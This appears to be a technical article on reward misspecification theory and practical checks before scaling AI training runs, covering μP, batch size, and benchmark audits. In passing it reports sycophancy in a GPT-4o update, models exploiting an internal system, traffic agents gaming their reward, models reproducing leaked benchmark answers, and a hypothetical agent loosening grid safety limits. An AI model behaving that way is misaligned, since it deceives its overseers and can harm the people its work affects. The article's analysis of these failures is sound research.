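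To see why p matters so much, suppose that all outcomes are divided at random into 1,000 groups, one for each situation the agent might face, and that only one group will turn out to be possible. The designer does not know which one, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in most of the groups. That takes about 4 bits per group, or 4,000 bits in total.

Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is impossibly large. They suggest describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula counts only the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, not those needed to describe it in full. If one outcome in a million were safe, picking one out would take about 20 bits. Half a gigabyte is far less than the text used to train a language model, though only some of that text reveals what people value.

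The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is unrealistic, because a short rule such as "keep the hospitals supplied with power" excludes a huge number of bad outcomes. In an extended version, Marklund and colleagues group outcomes that have the same value. They argue that grouping hardly helps if similar outcomes are all possible in the same environments. However, a broad group such as "the grid runs much as it does now" might be attainable in almost any environment. In that case, p would be close to 1, the minimum would fall to a few bits, and the theorem would no longer show that a safe proxy is out of reach.

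The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest possible proxy reward, and current models do neither. Developers usually freeze a model after training, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen model is not explicitly maximising its objective. They may be right that their result covers every objective AI companies now produce, but it doesn't follow that today's models will pursue those objectives to catastrophe.

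A second theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, shows how limited capability can be both safe and useful. A KL penalty keeps the agent close to the best policies that need no information, so it leans only slightly towards what the proxy favours. Suppose two ordinary ways to run a grid have true values of 0.4 and 0.6, so choosing at random gives an average of 0.5. A proxy that leads the agent to the better one 60% of the time raises the average to 0.52. The agent benefits from a crude proxy because all its likely choices are ordinary.

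If the ordinary policies sometimes differ in true value, the theorem guarantees that some suitable proxy and some level of optimisation give an improvement, however little information the proxy contains. The improvement may be small, and the theorem does not show designers how to find the right level.

### Can designers correct the objective as they go?

The most practical objection to these results is that designers can change a bad objective. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI began withdrawing a sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually correct a particular fault once they know about it, and that updating the objective should work better than settling it in advance. They leave open whether updating would prevent catastrophe.

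Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when correction is guaranteed to help. If the system might destroy a lot of something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only strategy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. If it never does this, designers can keep improving the true value by giving the system a proxy for whatever currently matters most relative to the resources it requires, and changing the proxy as conditions change.

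In the recommendation example, one more unit of revenue or engagement initially uses much less of the limited attention than one more unit of diversity or well-being, so optimising the first two is sensible. Once all four reach 5, one more unit of any of them uses the same amount of attention, and the designers should stop. To know when to stop, they need to know how well the community is doing, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as extremely hard to measure.

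Correction also has to come in time. The guarantee holds only if the system changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can respond, and does not stop them from changing its objective. OpenAI could quickly go back to an earlier GPT-4o, but the company took more than two months to discover that its models were exploiting an internal software system. If an agent loosened a power grid's safety limits, people might have no clear sign of it until a blackout.

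## What to check before adding compute

Nobody can yet calculate in advance when a proxy will turn harmful or a setup will stall, so a team has to test its own system before paying for a larger run. The cheapest tests should come first, because a bug in the training code can make every later result meaningless.

### Fit a tiny dataset

*A recipe for training neural networks* (Karpathy, 2019) recommends training a model on a few examples, as few as two, until it reaches the lowest possible loss. If a model with enough parameters can't memorise them, something is broken. A single perceptron learning "exclusive or" would fail this test with four examples.

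Checking the training setup matters because a misconfigured network seldom crashes. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* gives the example of code that mirrors some training images without changing the labels to match. The network can still do fairly well by learning to recognise mirrored images, so the bug can go unnoticed.

This check usually takes minutes, but it misses any fault that still allows memorisation. For example, an indexing error might include the target token in a language model's input, and the model would pass easily. Karpathy catches this by calculating which inputs affect a given prediction and confirming that later tokens do not. The check is also too short to reveal problems that develop slowly, such as loss of plasticity.

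### Predict a larger run

Next, the team trains several small models, fits a curve to the losses of all but the largest, and uses the curve to predict the largest model's loss. Suppose each run uses ten times the compute of the one before, and the first three losses are 3.20, 2.70 and 2.40. The second improvement is 0.6 times the first, so the basic scaling law predicts a further improvement of 0.18 and a loss of 2.22. If repeated runs differ by about 0.01, a result of 2.23 supports the curve, and a result of 2.35 means something has changed.

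If the largest of these four runs uses a hundredth of the planned compute, together they add about 1.1% to the total. Teams can also use a shorter run to predict the results of a longer one. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models on about 120 billion tokens and used a similar formula to estimate their losses at 500 billion. For reinforcement learning, teams can extrapolate with the saturating curve once a run is long enough to start levelling off.

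But a faulty setup can also scale predictably, as Kaplan's did in 2020, so the team has to check the settings themselves too.

### Does the learning rate carry over?

The best learning rate for a small model may be wrong for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best rate for a simple image classifier shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the network's width grew from 256 to 8,192 units per layer.

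Each unit in a hidden layer adds up weighted inputs from all n units in the layer before. Adam, the usual optimiser, changes every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. If those changes all push the sum in the same direction, it moves by about n times the learning rate, which can be far too much in a wide network. But if the rate were lowered everywhere to prevent this, the embedding table would barely learn, because it looks up one row per token and does not sum over the width.

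Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, gives each part of the network its own rule:

- The learning rate for hidden and output layers shrinks in proportion to 1/n.
- The learning rate for the embedding table stays the same.
- The output layer's starting weights have a variance proportional to 1/n² instead of 1/n.
- Attention, which compares pairs of vectors of length d, divides the results by d instead of √d.

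If a team finds that a learning rate of 0.01 works best at width 256, it would use 0.000625 for the hidden layers of a model of width 4,096 and keep 0.01 for the embeddings.

Yang and colleagues used this method to choose settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 by tuning a 40-million-parameter model. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, though the two runs also differed in numerical precision and attention type. A translation experiment gives cleaner evidence. Copying settings from a model a quarter as wide made training diverge under the standard rules, but under μP it worked slightly better than using the same compute to tune the full-size model.

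*Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) questions why μP works. It found that μP's assumption about updates pushing in the same direction holds only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, good transfer depends on weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. When μP divides η by 16, λ has to be 16 times larger to keep the shrinkage the same. In *GQA-μP* (2026), the variance of the best learning rate across model sizes fell from 1.34 under the standard rules to 0.048 under μP, and to 0.006 when weight decay was scaled too.

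In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and their standard version. Raising the embedding table's learning rate gave nearly all of μP's benefit. This is consistent with Kosson's result, because both versions already scaled the hidden layers' learning rate and the weight decay with width.

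Zhou and colleagues present the most direct challenge to μP. They fitted a formula for the best learning rate to models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. In their formula, ten times more parameters lowers the best rate by 40%, and ten times more data lowers it by 55%. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the fitted rate scored 43.5% on MMLU, compared with 42.2% for one trained with μP, and the fitted rate also gave better results at 12 billion parameters. The team suspects that a newer way of normalising attention has removed much of the instability that μP was meant to prevent. But they tested only mixture-of-experts models, which use part of the network for each token, and the MMLU difference is small.

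Both methods need testing before use. A team can try about seven learning rates at each of three small model sizes, then check whether its chosen rule would have picked a good rate for the largest. This test takes more compute than the earlier checks, and it can miss settings that fail only in longer runs or larger models.

### How large can a batch be?

Larger batches let more processors work at once, but beyond some size they waste compute. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a rule for where this happens. A batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient, the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With a batch of B examples and a well-chosen learning rate, the progress from one step is

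maximum progress/(1 + N/B)

Here N is the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, it is the total variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient. If N is 1,000, the rule gives these values:

| Batch size | Progress per step, as a share of the maximum | Progress per example, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
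| 10,000 | 91% | 9% |

The middle row shows the critical batch size, where training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data. The noise scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, across tasks where that size ranged from 20 to millions.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that the gradient noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude for OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The estimate assumes plain gradient descent, whereas language models usually train with Adam, and its simple form also assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction.

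Merrill and colleagues directly measured how large a batch can be before it noticeably worsens the loss. They continued training a saved copy of a model with several batch sizes, for 2 billion tokens each, and found the largest size that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. This limit started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens, in both models. By starting with small batches and doubling the size twice, they trained the smaller model to a slightly lower loss in 43% fewer steps.

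Each of these test branches covers only the next 2 billion tokens, about 0.3% of a 600-billion-token run, so it could miss harm that builds up slowly. The results also may not apply to reinforcement learning, where Khatri's team found that larger batches slowed early progress but raised the limit on final performance.

### Compare the training score with an independent one

None of these checks can reveal a misspecified objective. To find one, the team has to score several saved copies of the model with a measure that played no part in training and see whether that score rises with the training reward. The measure's errors also have to differ from the training reward's, which was not the case in OpenAI's user trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

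Human graders need about 67 hours to grade 400 answers at ten minutes each, and the resulting percentage still has a margin of error of up to five points either way. Quicker signals, such as the self-internalisation gap, a limit on KL divergence or a SimHack forecast, can help a team decide when to grade. They cannot replace grading, because none of them measures whether the answers are good.

### Audit the independent measure

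The independent measure can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems that experts had already screened, and a solution passes if it satisfies tests hidden from the model. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

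- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of the code, such as a function name that the problem never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem did not ask for.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark. Choosing problems this way helps find tests that reject correct work, but it is a poor way to find tests that accept bad work, since models tend to pass them.

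Leaked answers raised scores. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. All three models it tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of all tasks), while panels of five engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

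The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if the top model solved every sound task, between 8 and 14 points of its score must have come from tasks that one of the two reviews judged broken. Some of those tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution.

OpenAI ran these audits itself and chose the tasks and criteria. It also sells models that people compare on these benchmarks, so an independent repeat would be valuable. However, the examples it published from SWE-bench Verified make specific faults easy to verify.

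An audit is also slow. The first needed at least 828 reviews, and the second needed 1,430. A team can start by checking a random sample of passes and failures, which would reveal common faults in both directions but probably miss rare ones.

### Changes that appear only at scale

The large run can fail even if all of these checks succeed, because some problems appear only at larger scales. When Yang and colleagues trained networks under the standard rules with a small learning rate, wider networks did better until the width reached 2,048. Pan's traffic agents began parking on the ramp only once their networks were large enough. Kalra and Barkeshli use a poor fit as a warning of instabilities and sudden transitions, but that warning can appear only if the fitted runs already include the change.

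A larger trial leaves a smaller range of compute untested. If the largest trial uses a hundredth of the planned compute, a sudden change could occur anywhere in the remaining hundredfold range. A trial at a third of the planned compute narrows that range to threefold, but increases total compute by a third. Saving copies of the model during the main run and repeating the independent measurement on each takes less compute. This can't prevent a sudden failure, but it limits how much compute the team loses.

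### A worked budget decision

Suppose a team is using reinforcement learning to train a coding model. It has used 10,000 GPU-hours and has the budget for another 30,000. The training score comes from a short set of tests, and the independent score comes from a longer set on new problems. The numbers here are invented.

| GPU-hours | Training score | Independent score | Independent points gained per training point |
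|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 28% | – |
| 2,500 | 47% | 42% | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 55% | 47% | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 49% | 0.25 |

The curve fitted to the training score levels off at 80% and predicts that another 30,000 hours of compute would raise the score by 11 points, to 74%. At the latest rate of 0.25 independent-score points per training-score point, the independent score would rise by about 3 points. The true gain would probably be smaller, because the rate has been falling.

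Suppose correcting the setup would raise the ceiling from 80% to 85%. After the same 30,000 hours, the training score would be between 4 and 5 points higher than without the correction. The independent score would be only about one point higher, so the team postpones the correction.

Before paying for a better grader, engineers spend 25 hours reading 100 programs that passed the training tests but failed the independent ones. They find that 80 are wrong and 20 are correct. The independent tests are therefore a little too strict, but most of the gap between the two pass rates comes from wrong programs that the training tests accept.

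The team puts the equivalent of 6,000 GPU-hours into better training tests. It then returns to the model saved at 2,500 hours, before the gap between the training and independent scores had grown much, and trains it for 4,000 hours with the new tests. The independent score rises from 42% to 50%, or 0.8 points for each point gained on the training score. The old run needed 7,500 hours from the same starting point to reach 49%.

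That leaves 20,000 hours. The team uses 4,000 to compare setups, since raising the training score is now more useful. It uses the other 16,000 for the main run, which it splits into four equal stages because the pilot was too short to show where the new curve will level off. After each stage, the team measures the independent score and reads a sample of accepted programs. It stops if the score falls or a new trick is becoming more common.

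The team could reasonably have continued the original run if each one-point gain in the training score had still come with a 0.8-point gain in the independent score at 10,000 hours. The extra compute would then have raised the independent score by about 9 points. If both scores had instead levelled off together at 50%, the grader would have been a less likely cause, and the team should have compared training setups first.
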